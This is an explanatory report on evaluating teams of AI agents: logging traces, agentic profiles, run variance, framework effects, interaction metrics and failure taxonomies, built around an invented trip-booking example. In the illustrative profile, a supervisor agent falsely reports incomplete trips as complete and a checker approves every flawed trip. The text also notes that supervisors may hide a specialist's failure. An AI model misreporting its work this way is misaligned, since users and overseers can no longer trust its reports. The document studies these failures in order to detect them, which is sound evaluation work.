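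The simplest measure is how much the user's opinion changes. The evaluator should record both the total change and the change towards the agents' position, to distinguish users the agents persuade from users who become more opposed. To see whether the change helped, the evaluator should compare the user's accuracy after the advice with their accuracy before it. The evaluator should also compare it with the accuracy the user would have achieved by always copying the agents, because people can improve and still do worse than the advice they received.

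Reliance on wrong advice is the share of right first answers that users abandon when the agents are wrong. Evaluators should also measure the share of wrong first answers that users correct when the agents are right. A user who always follows the agents scores perfectly on the second measure and as badly as possible on the first, while a user who always ignores them does the reverse. Asking users whether they felt pressure can't replace these measures, because Tsuchiya and Baba's participants reported little pressure but still gave up many right answers.

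Users should also rate their confidence before and after the advice. The evaluator can then examine changes in confidence separately for right and wrong answers, since increased confidence in a wrong answer is harmful.

The evaluator can also test whether users know which agent said what. Tsuchiya and Baba made participants identify the features that each AI had highlighted, which checks that they read the advice. A stricter test would hide the agents' names afterwards and ask users to match each claim to the agent that made it and the source it came from. For example, a traveller may remember that every agent confirmed the dates, but not that only the flight agent saw the timetable. That traveller will probably overestimate the evidence for the dates.

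### Showing the exchange or one answer

One merged answer from the supervisor is appealing because the user deals with one agent and does not have to follow and coordinate several (Schömbs, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *From Conversation to Orchestration*). It also spares the user the social pressure of a visible majority. In Tsuchiya and Baba's experiment, users who saw advice split three to two did not become more accurate, which suggests a further advantage of merging.

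Merging the agents' answers can turn a three-to-two split into a confident recommendation. Schömbs and colleagues point out that a supervisor agent may hide or ignore a specialist agent's failure, while the user judges the whole team by the supervisor's manner. They imagine a sales agent that proposes cutting a price to close a deal and a pricing agent that refuses. The user might want to settle that conflict, but can do so only if the team reveals it. They support these points with design arguments, not user tests.

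Some experimental evidence supports letting users see agents disagree. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that debate helped human judges in an experiment that also included consultancy and group deliberation. Debate is an unusually favourable case, though, because someone has to argue the other side. If agents have already persuaded one another to agree, the user may see only a unanimous last round. A developer could also stage the exchange, as Sasaki and Inaba did when they scripted the point at which the second agent gave in.

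A compromise is to give one answer with any unresolved disagreement and the source of each important claim. Lee and Lee similarly propose showing users whether agents share tools, memory or sources, and whether they are reusing the same evidence. For the Copenhagen trip, the supervisor could have written that the hotel dates came from the flight agent's report and that no other agent had checked the landing time. The traveller could have read this much faster than the full exchange, and it might have prompted them to ask the question that the team never asked.

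An evaluator can compare these displays without running the team again. The merged answer, the full exchange and the answer with sources can all come from the same recorded runs, and the evaluator can randomly assign each user to one display. If the full exchange makes users more confident but no more accurate, the developer has little reason to show it by default.

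## Recording the team's work and describing the team as a whole

An evaluator can only examine what the trace contains. Suppose the trace of the Copenhagen run held only the agents' messages. The flight agent's report would give Tuesday as the arrival day, but the evaluator could not tell whether the agent had seen the landing time and left it out or the airline's system had never supplied it. A developer would fix the first fault in the agent's instructions and the second in the booking tool.

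### What to record

Logs that omit the agents' inputs are common, and they can make failures hard to trace. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 184 failed runs from an earlier collection that kept only outputs. They judged that developers could not reliably find the source of the failure in at least 21% of them. For each run, their own collection stores the task, each agent's prompt and tools, and the team's design and code. For each step, it stores the agent's name, its full input and output, and any tool call with its arguments, result and status. A small program between the agents and their models copies every request and response, so the developer does not have to change the agents.

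A fuller log for the trip-booking team would contain the following:

| Record | A question it helps to answer |
|---|---|
| Each agent's full input | Had the flight agent seen that the plane landed at 00:35? |
| Each agent's output | Did it report the hour, or only the day? |
| Sender, recipient and time of each message | Did the supervisor learn the landing time before it ordered the hotel? |
| Tool calls, with arguments, results and status | Did the hotel confirm the dates that the agent requested? |
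| Reads from and writes to shared memory | Did an agent learn something without receiving a message? |
| Versions of the models, prompts, tools and other software | Did the developer change anything between two runs? |
| Tokens (the units of text that model providers charge for), price and duration of each step | Which agent accounts for the cost and the wait? |
| Retries and the reasons for them | Did the booking work at the first attempt? |
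| How the run ended, and whether the result was right | Did the team finish, and did it finish with a usable trip? |

Shared memory is easy to overlook. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), who present *MAESTRO*, a suite of tools for running and recording teams, note that agents in some teams read and write a common scratchpad instead of calling one another directly. A log of messages alone would not show what those agents learned from the scratchpad.

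The last row needs two separate entries because a run can finish normally and still fail. About 75% of the failures that Ma and colleagues counted were plausible-looking answers that were wrong or too thin to use, with no error signal. A developer who reviewed only crashes and timeouts would miss them. A run can also time out after an agent has found the right answer, as happened in one team where the planner kept rejecting it. A judge that later reads the history without the record of the timeout might count such a run as a success.

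Even a careful developer may find gaps in the log. Most teams run on a framework, the software that passes messages between agents, formats their prompts and carries out their tool calls. Ma and colleagues found that LangGraph, a popular framework, dropped the token counts for one kind of model call even when the provider supported them, which would make a team look cheaper than it was. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for monitoring software, has begun to define common fields for agents, in *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, and for model calls, in *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*. An April 2026 copy of the second was still marked as in development. A shared format does not help much if the framework drops the data, so the developer should compare a few logged totals with the provider's bill.

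Detailed logging can also slow the team down, so a comparison of delays is fair only if both teams run with the same logging. A full trace contains whatever the traveller disclosed, which may include passport details, so the developer has to decide who may read the trace and when to delete it.

### The agentic profile of a single agent

A trace describes only one run, so a developer deciding how much oversight a system needs also wants a description of what it can do in general. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, propose an "agentic profile" with four dimensions, each on a scale from 0 to 5. Autonomy is how far the agent acts without direction from its principal, usually the person it works for. Efficacy is how much it can change its environment, and how much that environment matters to people. Goal complexity is how far it can break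 down and balance difficult goals, and generality is the range of tasks it can handle.

| Dimension | Level 1 | Level 3 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy (A) | Does a single task by itself | Does most tasks by itself but needs input for critical decisions | Does every task without oversight |
| Efficacy (E) | Has a limited effect in a simulation | Has, for example, a limited effect on the physical world | Has near-complete control of a physical environment |
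| Goal complexity (GC) | Pursues one goal directly | Breaks a goal into subgoals and pursues them fairly directly | Sets its own goals without limit and interprets vague ones |
| Generality (G) | Masters one task | Works in several domains that need different abilities | Does all human cognitive tasks |

To score an agent's efficacy, an evaluator rates its impact as constrained (1), intermediate (2) or comprehensive (3), then adds 0 if the environment is simulated, 1 if the agent affects the world only through people, or 2 if it acts on physical things directly. An agent that can only observe scores 0 in every environment. This sum is a shorthand for Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's matrix. Quite different agents can get the same score. For example, an agent with comprehensive impact in a simulation and one with constrained impact on the physical world both score 3.

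One of their examples is Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, with tools such as web browser control. They rate it A.3, E.3, GC.4 and G.3. ChatGPT-3.5, which could only converse, gets A.2, E.2, GC.3 and G.3. The two have the same generality, but the newer system can carry out longer sequences of actions and affect the world more directly. A Waymo self-driving car scores A.4, E.4, GC.4 and G.2, so it is more autonomous but narrower than either chat model.

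Kasirzadeh and Gabriel assigned the scores by judgement, and they say that each dimension still needs proper measures. They also stress that a profile changes when a developer adds tools or memory or deploys the agent somewhere new, and they leave open how much an agent must change before it counts as a different one. Another limit for evaluation is that the levels describe what an agent can do but not how often it succeeds. Two flight agents could share a profile even if one books the wrong date five times as often.

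### Applying the profile to a team

All four of Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's examples are single systems, so applying their dimensions to a team is an inference. Giving the team the highest score among its members on each dimension probably works best for efficacy, and even there the score is only a minimum. If one agent can spend the traveller's money, the team can too, unless another part of the system blocks the payment. But agents can do more together than any of them can alone. If one agent can read the traveller's email and another can post on public websites, together they could publish a private message. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) mentions the more serious possibility that agents might combine individually harmless capabilities to carry out a cyberattack.

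A team can also be more general than its strongest member because its members do different tasks. For example, only the team as a whole can book both flights and hotels when each is handled by a separate agent. Adding up the members' tasks shows the range of requests the team can attempt, but not whether it handles the connections between tasks, such as matching the hotel night to the flight's landing time.

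A team's autonomy is harder to infer from its members, because a specialist and the team can have different principals. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel accept that an agent may take direction from another AI system. A hotel agent that asks the supervisor before every booking has little autonomy, but the team has a great deal if the supervisor approves each booking without asking the traveller. Developers could therefore make every specialist more dependent on the supervisor without giving the traveller any more control.

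*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compares members with their team on goal complexity, though with a different scale. It describes two teams at ExxonMobil and rates their technical capability from C1 to C5. In the first, a supervisor receives a request such as "find and fix data gaps" and has one agent find the gap, another diagnose the cause and a third start the repair. Each specialist rates C3, which means it can complete a task that a person defines. The team rates C4 because it can work out the tasks from a goal. Zheng and colleagues conclude that evaluators should assess capability for the composed system.

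Their second team also has a supervisor and specialists, but the supervisor only sends each engineer's question to the right specialist, and the team stays at C3. A supervisor therefore raises the rating only if it plans across the specialists' work. The company's own staff assigned these ratings and gave no success rates, so the ratings illustrate how a team could differ from its members but are weak evidence that it does. Combining agents also does not always help. A single agent that made both Copenhagen bookings might have noticed the missing night.

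Zheng and colleagues separate what a team can do from what its owner permits. The data team could run its repairs alone, but a person approves the consequential ones because an unsupervised repair might corrupt other data. The second team is only permitted to give advice. It is useful to list capability and permission separately in a team profile because they change for different reasons. A new model may suddenly raise the team's capability, but the permission should change only when somebody decides to change it.

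A group's goals may also differ from its members'. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) treats the emergence of new goals in a collective separately from that of new capabilities. The agentic profile records how complex a goal the system can pursue, but not which goal it pursues in practice. A travel team might consistently sacrifice the traveller's sleep to save money, even though no agent has that aim. An evaluator would find this in the user outcomes, which is one reason to record them on the same page as the team's capabilities.

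### Why one run is not a profile

Ma and colleagues used MAESTRO to profile 12 teams of three to six agents, mostly official examples from agent frameworks. They ran each team at least 20 times on small and mid-sized Gemini and GPT models, with a ten-minute limit per run. The tools recorded the calls between agents, the tokens, cost and duration of each step, the retries, the processor and memory use, and the outcome.

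The same pairs of agents tended to interact in every run. On a scale from 0 (no pairs in common) to 1 (identical pairs), two runs of the same team scored 0.86 on average. The order of the interactions was less stable, at 0.65 on a similar scale. *Peeking Under the Hood of Multi-Agent Systems* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a later and shorter paper on the same 12 teams, reports averages of 0.79 and 0.61. The order is again less stable than the pairs, but the difference between the two papers' averages is a reason not to rely on the second decimal place.

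Scores vary widely between teams. A financial-analysis team scored only 0.07 for pairs and 0.04 for order in the later paper, because its supervisor decides during the run which specialists to use and when to stop. A travel-planning team scored a perfect 1.0 on both measures in the first paper, because its framework made the agents speak in a fixed rotation. (The later paper gives the perfect score to a different team but explains it by the same rotation, which is a feature of the travel team's framework, so one of the labels is probably wrong.) Neither extreme is good or bad in itself, since a team can follow the same steps every time and still book the wrong hotel.

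Cost, delay and accuracy also varied, and the more expensive teams were not the more accurate ones. Three of the teams answered the same set of questions. CRAG, which is built to look up information and check that it is relevant, cost a median of $0.0010 per task and was right 70.6% of the time. Plan-and-Execute, a general design that writes a plan and revises it after each step, cost $0.0126 and was right 48.3% of the time. The questions suited CRAG because looking things up helped answer them, so the result doesn't show that simple teams are better in general. It does show that developers can't assume a more expensive team does better work. Tools also helped some teams more than others. Web search raised CRAG's accuracy by a median of 35.7%, but it improved Plan-and-Execute's in only a third of the comparisons.

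A single run of Plan-and-Execute would have been a poor guide to how long a user would wait. The median run took 101.5 seconds, but the middle half of runs ranged from 30.6 to 356.6 seconds. Averages can also mislead. Across the teams that ran on GPT-4o-mini, the median accuracy was 71%, but some very poor results pulled the mean down to 48%.

An evaluator should repeat the same request many times and report the number of runs, the share that succeeded with a confidence interval, and the median, the range of the middle half, and the worst case for cost and delay. The evaluator should report runs of different requests separately, because a team that always succeeds on easy trips and always fails on hard ones differs from a team that is erratic on every trip. Twenty runs are a reasonable start but a small sample, since a fault that occurs in 5% of runs has about a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of not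 appearing in any of them.

### The framework as part of the team

A developer who reports only the model leaves out the framework, which can matter almost as much. *MASEval* (Emde, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind the software library that reproduces the AWS tests, compares the same teams built in three frameworks, smolagents, LangGraph and LlamaIndex. Each version ran on three mid-priced models, GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, in six task domains. The tools, communication structure, simulated users and limits stayed the same, but each framework kept its own default prompts, way of presenting tools and error handling.

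Switching from the best model to the worst changed the score by 14.2 percentage points on average, and switching frameworks changed it by 12.4 points. On the AWS travel scenarios, a team running on Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 90.4 with smolagents and 59.5 with LlamaIndex. The framework could also affect security. In a travel-planning test where an outside agent attacked the user's agent, Gemini 3.0 Flash resisted 93.8% of attacks with LlamaIndex and 60.0% with LangGraph.

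These ranges overstate both effects, because the best of three noisy scores will exceed the worst even if the choice makes no difference. Emde and colleagues also warn against reading much into individual pairings. They chose models of similar price and ability, and expect a comparison between cheap and expensive models to show a larger effect of the model. The safer conclusion is that, among similar models, the framework is too important to leave out.

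One failure in the traces shows how the framework can have this effect. Smolagents required a tool call at every step, and asking the user a question counted as one. GPT-5-mini kept asking for clarification. After it reached the limit of five questions, it misread the error message and repeated the call up to 23 times, rephrasing the question each time. Some of these runs eventually succeeded, but they often used at least ten times as many tokens as other models did. Among the models and frameworks tested, only the combination of GPT-5-mini and smolagents had this problem, so a profile of either one alone would have missed it.

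### A profile of the trip-booking team

The profile below covers 20 runs of the Copenhagen request in a trial booking system with fixed prices. All the figures are invented. The levels come from Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scales, and applying those scales to a team is an inference.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| **Composition** | Supervisor, flight agent, hotel agent and checker, all on the same model; exact versions of the model, prompts, tools and framework |
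| **Structure** | The other three agents message only the supervisor; no shared memory; only the supervisor answers the traveller |
| **Powers: autonomy** | A.4 for the team, which completes the booking without asking the traveller; A.1 for the hotel agent, which does one task on the supervisor's orders |
| **Powers: efficacy** | E.2 to E.3: can spend real money, but only on flights and hotels |
| **Powers: goal complexity** | GC.3: splits the trip into bookings and pursues each directly |
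| **Powers: generality** | G.2 for the team, G.1 for the flight and hotel agents |
| **Permission** | May pay up to €700 without approval |
| **Variation between runs** | Same pairs of agents in all 20 runs, different order in 4; median time 95 seconds, middle half 80 to 130, longest 410; median model and tool cost €0.30, highest €1.10 |
| **Interaction measures** | Landing time reached the supervisor in 15 runs; checker approved all 20 trips |
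| **User outcomes: result** | Every condition held in 14 of 20 runs (70%, 95% interval 48% to 85%); no room for Monday night in the other 6 |
| **User outcomes: price** | €640 in the 14 successful runs, €460 in the 6 failures |
| **User outcomes: final report** | False in 6 runs, where the supervisor described the trip as complete |
| **User outcomes: side effects** | No extra bookings or charges found |
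| **Not yet tested** | Traveller's satisfaction; effect on the traveller's judgement; other requests |

The efficacy entry is a range because an online booking does not fit the scale neatly. The agent pays without human involvement, but it does not handle physical objects. Recording what the team can buy, and for how much, is more useful than arguing about the number.

The mean price, €586, is a poor summary because it is not the price of any trip the team booked and it makes the failures look like savings. The interaction measures give a reason to question the checker, which approved every incomplete trip. The landing time also seems to matter. The supervisor received it in 15 runs, and 14 of those must have succeeded if no run succeeded without it. The profile does not record how many of the 15 succeeded, so the evaluator would have to check the traces.

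The developer should date the page and repeat the runs after any change to a model, prompt, tool, framework or permission.

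## Measuring the interaction between agents

The trip-booking team's profile included two interaction measures. The landing time reached the supervisor in 15 of 20 runs, and the checker approved every trip. These counts are easy to interpret only because the evaluator already knew that the hotel booking depended on the landing time. An evaluator who doesn't know a team's weak point in advance needs more general measures. The main ones suit different questions and need different data.

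| Question | What the evaluator computes | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| How much do the agents communicate? | Messages per pair of agents | A list of messages |
| Is information shared, added or lost? | Share of claims that match or survive | The text of every message and of the original source |
| Is information combined into an answer? | Partial score minus success rate | The answers and a correct solution |
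| Did one agent's work enable another's? | Share of actions that led to the result | Every action, in order, from a successful run |
| Does the group carry information its members do not? | How well the group's state predicts its future, minus how well each agent's does | A number from each agent over many rounds |
| What kind of thing went wrong? | Labels for types of failure | The full trace of a failed run |

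### Counting messages

*SILO-BENCH*, a set of tests by Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) in which agents have to pool their data, includes a measure called communication density. It divides the number of messages by the number of ordered pairs among the N agents:

*density = messages / (N × (N − 1))*

The Copenhagen team has four agents and so 12 ordered pairs. The supervisor sent one message to each of the other agents and presumably got one reply from each, so messages passed between six of the 12 pairs, a density of 0.5. If the flight agent had added "at 00:35" to its report, the traveller would probably have had a room, but the density would still have been 0.5.

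Counting messages by what they contain is therefore more useful. *CollabSim* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a framework for experiments on cooperating agents, uses a mention rate, the share of messages that contain critical information held by only some of the agents. If the landing time is the critical fact, the rate for the Copenhagen run is zero. However, the evaluator has to know the critical facts beforehand, and an agent that repeats a fact raises the rate without adding information.

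The CollabSim software also questions every agent after each action about the state of the task and its teammates' intentions, then measures how similar the agents' answers are. These similarity scores may be a poor measure of cooperation, because agents can describe a situation in similar words without being able to act on it together. In a trading game, agents running on Llama-4 scored 0.88 and 0.90 with two prompts but accepted no trade offers. Agents running on Claude 4.6 Sonnet scored lower, at 0.79 and 0.81, but accepted 37% and 67% of offers.

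### Is information shared, added or lost?

Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Final Outcomes*, propose a method called RIVER that follows individual claims through a discussion. It works as follows:

1. A language model splits the source text and each agent's message into claims that each state one thing. It also gives each claim a stance score, from 0 if the agent rejects the claim to 1 if the agent strongly supports it.
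2. A second model scores how closely two claims match, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. Scores below 0.75 count as 0, so that claims about the same topic do not match unless they state nearly the same thing.
3. The second model also compares each agent's claims with the source. A claim that the source does not support, again with a threshold of 0.75, is an extension.

The convergence score, which Jiang and colleagues call Informational Unity, measures how far agents state the same things and take the same view of them. For agents A and B, the score in one direction is:

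*U(A→B) = average, over A's claims, of the best value of (match score × stance agreement) among B's claims*

Stance agreement is 1 minus the difference between the two stance scores. A pair's score is the mean of its scores in the two directions, and a group's score is the mean over all its pairs.

Suppose A makes four claims, B makes three, and they take the same stance wherever their claims match. A's best match scores are 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0, and B's are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.8. The score from A to B is 2.5 / 4 = 0.625, and the score from B to A is 2.5 / 3 = 0.833, so the pair's score is their average, 0.729. The two scores differ because A made a claim that B did not. If A fully supported the first claim while B was neutral about it (stances of 1 and 0.5), the first match would contribute 0.45 instead of 0.9, and the pair's score would fall to about 0.60. A low score can therefore mean that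 the agents disagree or that they are discussing different things, and the evaluator has to read the claims to find out which.

RIVER has five other measures:

| Dimension | Measure | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration | Unique Claim Count | Number of distinct claims, after grouping those that match across agents |
| Exploration | Extension Rate | Share of an agent's claims that go beyond the source |
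| Retention | Original News Retention | How fully an agent's latest message preserves each fact in the source, on average |
| Retention | Survival Rate | How fully the next stage preserves each extension, on average |
| Retention | Claim Survival Length | Number of stages for which an extension lasts |

The retention measures seem the most useful for a team that divides its work. Suppose the airline's confirmation for Copenhagen contains five facts: the arrival day, the arrival time, the departure day, the departure time and the price. The flight agent reported three of them, so its retention is 0.6. The evaluator can see from this score that something was lost and where. But RIVER gives every claim the same weight, so an agent that reported the arrival time and left out the price and the departure time would also score 0.6, even though its report might have saved the trip. Low convergence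 is less worrying in such a team, because the hotel agent does not need to know the fare.

Jiang and colleagues compared only the convergence score with human data. In three datasets, it correlated with measures of agreement or shared content at 0.64, 0.73 and 0.99. The 0.64 comes from people's summaries of ten topics, the only test of the whole method on ordinary prose. With only ten topics, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.02 to 0.91. The two higher correlations are weaker evidence than their size suggests. The 0.73 comes from 33 questionnaire items that all the participants rated, so no model had to split or match claims. The 0.99 comes from 16 cases built from votes and selected so that people either clearly agreed or were clearly divided.

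When Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite rated convergence directly, without splitting the text into claims, its ratings had a correlation of −0.11 with the human data, compared with 0.64 for RIVER. With the newer Gemini 3.8 Flash, direct ratings reached 0.62 and RIVER 0.68. An evaluator with a recent model may not need RIVER to get a single convergence score, but still needs RIVER or a similar method to find out which claim disappeared.

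In their main experiment, Jiang and colleagues asked groups of five GPT-4o-mini agents to discuss 40 short news cases. In three of the structured methods, every agent repeatedly saw the group's pooled contributions. In a fourth, a relay, each agent received one other agent's idea and passed on its response. Convergence was 0.36 in both the pooled and relay groups when the agents had worked alone. By the end of a discussion, it had risen to 0.63 on average in the pooled groups and fallen to 0.29 in the relay groups. The relay groups also made more distinct claims, about 14 at each stage compared with 10 or 11, and their extensions lasted longer.

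Some versions of these methods added demands, such as protecting minority views or stating the strongest opposing argument. With these demands, groups made more distinct claims but converged less and retained less of the source. In Policy Delphi, a pooled method, the number of distinct claims rose from 10.6 to 16.5, while convergence fell from 0.49 to 0.24 and retention of the source fell from 0.68 to 0.55. A developer who tells a checker to raise objections might therefore want to test whether the agents' final answer still includes the original facts.

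The method itself produces part of this pattern. When claims match across agents, convergence rises and the number of distinct claims falls, so the strong negative correlation between the two (−0.82) is not surprising. In another pooled method, the version without the extra demands also told agents to add no new claims after the first stage, which by itself would make their claims more alike. The contrast between pooling and relay is more convincing because the groups started from the same point, but it comes from one small model and from open-ended discussions with no correct answer. As Jiang and colleagues acknowledge, agents can converge on something false.

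### Is information combined into an answer?

An agent can receive every fact it needs and still draw the wrong conclusion. Liu and colleagues try to isolate this kind of failure with 30 computing problems, such as finding the largest number in a list or sorting it. They divide the data equally among 2 to 100 agents, which exchange messages or files, and every agent then submits an answer. Two scores describe the result:

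*success S = share of agents whose answer is exactly right*

*partial correctness P = average quality of the agents' answers, from 0 to 1*

A run counts as successful only if all the agents are right. The definition of quality, P, depends on the group of problems. In the simplest group, P is the share of agents whose answer is close enough to the right one. In the middle group, it is the share of elements that are correct, and in the hardest group, it is based on the longest stretch of the answer in the correct order.

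Liu and colleagues interpret the gap, P − S, as performance lost when agents combine information rather than when they communicate it. DeepSeek-V3.1, the best of the three open models they tested, had a partial score of 88% and a success rate of 62% on the simplest problems. They conclude from this gap of 26 points that the agents collectively held nearly all the information they needed. (The gap was 25 points on the middle group and 16 on the hardest. These figures are approximate, since the overall partial score in the paper, 47%, does not match the average of the three groups, about 59%.)

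The conclusion does not follow from the gap alone, because on the simplest problems P measures how close the answers are, not what the agents know. An agent that receives only 99 of the 100 numbers and adds them correctly may submit nearly the right total, and so may an agent that receives all 100 but makes a small addition error. Both errors add to the gap, although only the first agent lacks information.

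Liu and colleagues' own analysis of about 300 runs supports a more mixed explanation. They combined automatic rules with two human annotators, whose agreement was high (Cohen's kappa of 0.87, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). In 37% of the runs, an agent submitted its answer before contacting enough of the others. In 30%, the agents finished with different answers, and in 29%, an agent had all the data but computed the answer wrongly. The categories overlap, but missing information was at least as common as a failure to combine it.

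The gap would mislead an evaluator of the trip-booking team in the same way. In the profile's 20 runs, 14 trips met all four conditions and 6 met three, so the average partial score is 92.5%, the success rate is 70% and the gap is 22.5 points. On Liu and colleagues' interpretation, the team mostly fails to combine what it knows. But the supervisor received the landing time in only 15 runs. If no run can succeed without the landing time, five of the six failures happened because the supervisor never received it, and only one because the team failed to use it.

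For a team like this, it is better to measure the two steps separately:

*success rate = share of runs in which the deciding agent has every necessary fact × success rate in those runs*

This gives 15/20 × 14/15 = 75% × 93% = 70%. The developer should start with the flight agent's report, because the supervisor nearly always uses the landing time when given it. The calculation requires a list of necessary facts and a log of the supervisor's inputs. It fails if the team can succeed by luck without one of those facts.

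### Did one agent's work enable another's?

*AgentWorld*, by Shu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), tests teams of 3 to 20 agents in an online role-playing game. The agents have different skills and can coordinate only by chat, and a program checks whether they complete each task. In one task, a lumberjack, a woodworker and a wizard have to make a magic staff, which needs five sticks and a bead. The lumberjack supplies logs, and the woodworker turns them into sticks.

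Shu, Zhang and colleagues measure how much of the agents' activity led to the result by building a causal action graph, in which an arrow runs from one action to another that it made possible:

1. A language model reads the trace and picks out the actions that directly completed the task, such as crafting the staff.
2. The model works backwards one round at a time. In each round, it marks any action that enabled an action already marked, for example by supplying materials, moving an agent to the right place or passing on useful information.
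3. The score, called Causal Collaboration Effectiveness (CCE), is the number of marked actions divided by the number of all actions.

In one successful attempt at making the staff, the agents took 27 actions and the model marked 12 of them as contributing, so the team's score is 12/27, or 44%. The same calculation for a single agent gives the share of its own actions that contributed. This second figure is necessary because the team's score doesn't distinguish an agent's help to itself from its help to others. To find out whether one agent's work enabled another's, an evaluator should also count the arrows between agents.

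A failed task scores 0 by definition. Gemini 3 Flash, the best model, averaged 0.320, but it completed only 52% of the tasks. About 61% of its actions in those tasks contributed to success, and the judge never assessed its actions in the tasks it failed. The average therefore doesn't support Shu, Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that less than a third of all actions contribute to success.

Dividing each model's average by its success rate gives the approximate score on successful tasks alone. The table shows the results for each of the three models that served as judge.

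| Agents' model | Success rate | Average over all tasks (GPT-4.1 as judge) | Successes only, GPT-4.1 | Successes only, Claude Sonnet 4 | Successes only, Llama-4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 52% | 0.320 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45% | 0.294 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 36% | 0.206 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| DeepSeek R1-70B | 20% | 0.125 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.74 |

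Over all tasks, the four models rank in the same order whichever judge is used, and Shu, Zhang and colleagues present this as evidence that the measure is robust. However, ranking the models by success rate, which a program determines, not the judge, gives the same order. On successful tasks alone, each judge ranks a different model first. The measure may still help find wasted effort in a particular run, but these data do not show that it can rank models by how well they collaborate.

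The individual judgements are moderately reliable. One human annotator agreed with GPT-4.1 on 69 of 84 actions (kappa = 0.64). The judge is instructed to include any action that was even somewhat helpful, so the score is closer to an upper limit than to a best estimate.

The zero for failed runs is a serious limitation for a developer, who usually wants to know what went wrong. The Copenhagen run would score 0 whether the agents had nearly succeeded or done nothing. Precautions are also hard to score. If the checker examines a good trip and finds no mistake, it is not clear that any later action depended on the check, but a sensible developer would still keep the checker. The arrows are also only a model's output about which actions enabled others. To test them, someone would have to remove an action and rerun the task.

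### Does the group carry information its members do not?

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) presents a statistical test for one version of a claim developers often make, that a team is more than the sum of its parts. The agents play a game in which each proposes a whole number and the numbers have to add up to a hidden target. They cannot send messages and do not know how many agents are playing. After each round, they learn only whether the total was too high or too low. If they all react the same way, the total swings back and forth, so they do better if some adjust more than others.

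The test uses mutual information, written *I*, which is the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. It compares how well the group's present state predicts its next state with how well the agents' individual choices do:

*synergy score = I(group now; group next) − sum over agents of I(agent now; group next)*

Here the group's state is the difference between the total and the target, and an agent's state is the difference between its guess and an equal share of the target. A positive score means that the group as a whole carries predictive information that the agents do not carry separately.

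For example, suppose that two agents each choose "high" or "low", and the state of the group is whether their choices match. This state carries over to the next round, but each agent's own choice is as random as a coin toss. The group's state then gives one bit of information about the next round and each agent's choice gives none, so the score is 1 − 0 = 1. Now suppose that the agents always make the same choice and repeat it in the next round, and that the group's state is that choice. The group's state and each agent's choice then all give one bit, so the score is 1 − 2 = −1. The score subtracts the same bit twice, once for each agent, so a large group with much duplicated information can get a negative score even if it also has synergy.

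Random variation can produce a positive score, so Riedl compared each group with shuffled versions of its own data. One shuffle breaks the link between a guess and the agent that made it. Another shifts the agents' guesses in time, which preserves each agent's pattern but removes the coordination between agents.

In the main experiment, Riedl ran 600 groups of ten agents on GPT-4.1. Only about 3.5% of the groups had a significant score at the 5% level, which is no more than chance would produce. The evidence for synergy comes from the pooled result for all the groups, which was highly significant. The test can therefore provide evidence that a kind of team tends to have synergy, but little evidence about a particular run.

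Riedl also gave the agents in some groups distinct personalities, and those in other groups both personalities and an instruction to think about what the other agents might do. The joint behaviour of three agents predicted the group's next state better than chance only in the groups with the instruction. Even there, adding the third agent to the best pair barely improved the prediction, so the agents coordinated mostly in pairs. Success rates did not differ significantly across the three conditions.

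This test doesn't require a language model as judge, but it is impractical for most teams that serve one user because it requires a number from every agent in each of many rounds. The trip-booking agents mostly speak once each, in words. The test may suit agents that repeatedly adjust a forecast or a price. Even for those agents, synergy in this sense describes how their choices fit together, and Riedl does not claim that a group outperforms a single agent.

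### Labelling the types of failure

An evaluator can read the traces and label what went wrong instead of computing a score. The best-known set of labels comes from *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025), which studied seven frameworks with help from expert annotators and identified 14 types of failure in three categories. The shares in the table come from an early version of this work, as reported in *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

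| Category | Examples | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Specification (later called system design) | Ignores the task's instructions; repeats finished steps; loses the conversation history | 41.8% |
| Inter-agent misalignment | Withholds information; ignores another agent's input; does not ask for clarification | 36.9% |
| Task verification | Stops too early; checks the result incompletely or wrongly | 21.3% |

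These percentages add up to 100, so they show how the failures divide among the categories, not how often teams fail. Cemri and colleagues used older models, such as GPT-4, Claude 3 and Qwen2.5, and newer ones may make different mistakes.

Human annotators applied the labels consistently, with a kappa of 0.88. Because reading traces is slow, Cemri and colleagues also had a language model label more than 1,600 of them. According to the blog post *multi agent systems fail like organizations*, the model matched human labels with 94% accuracy and a kappa of 0.77. These figures imply that the model and the humans would agree about 74% of the time by chance, presumably because most types of failure are absent from most traces. Kappa corrects for chance agreement, so it is the better guide to how well the model labels traces. It was similar, at 0.79, on two systems the model had not been calibrated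 on.

The Copenhagen run would probably get at least three labels: information withholding for the flight agent, failure to ask for clarification for the supervisor, and incomplete verification for the checker. The labels give the developer three specific things to repair, which no density or convergence score does. But the developer can't tell from them which omission was decisive, or whether repairing one would have been enough.

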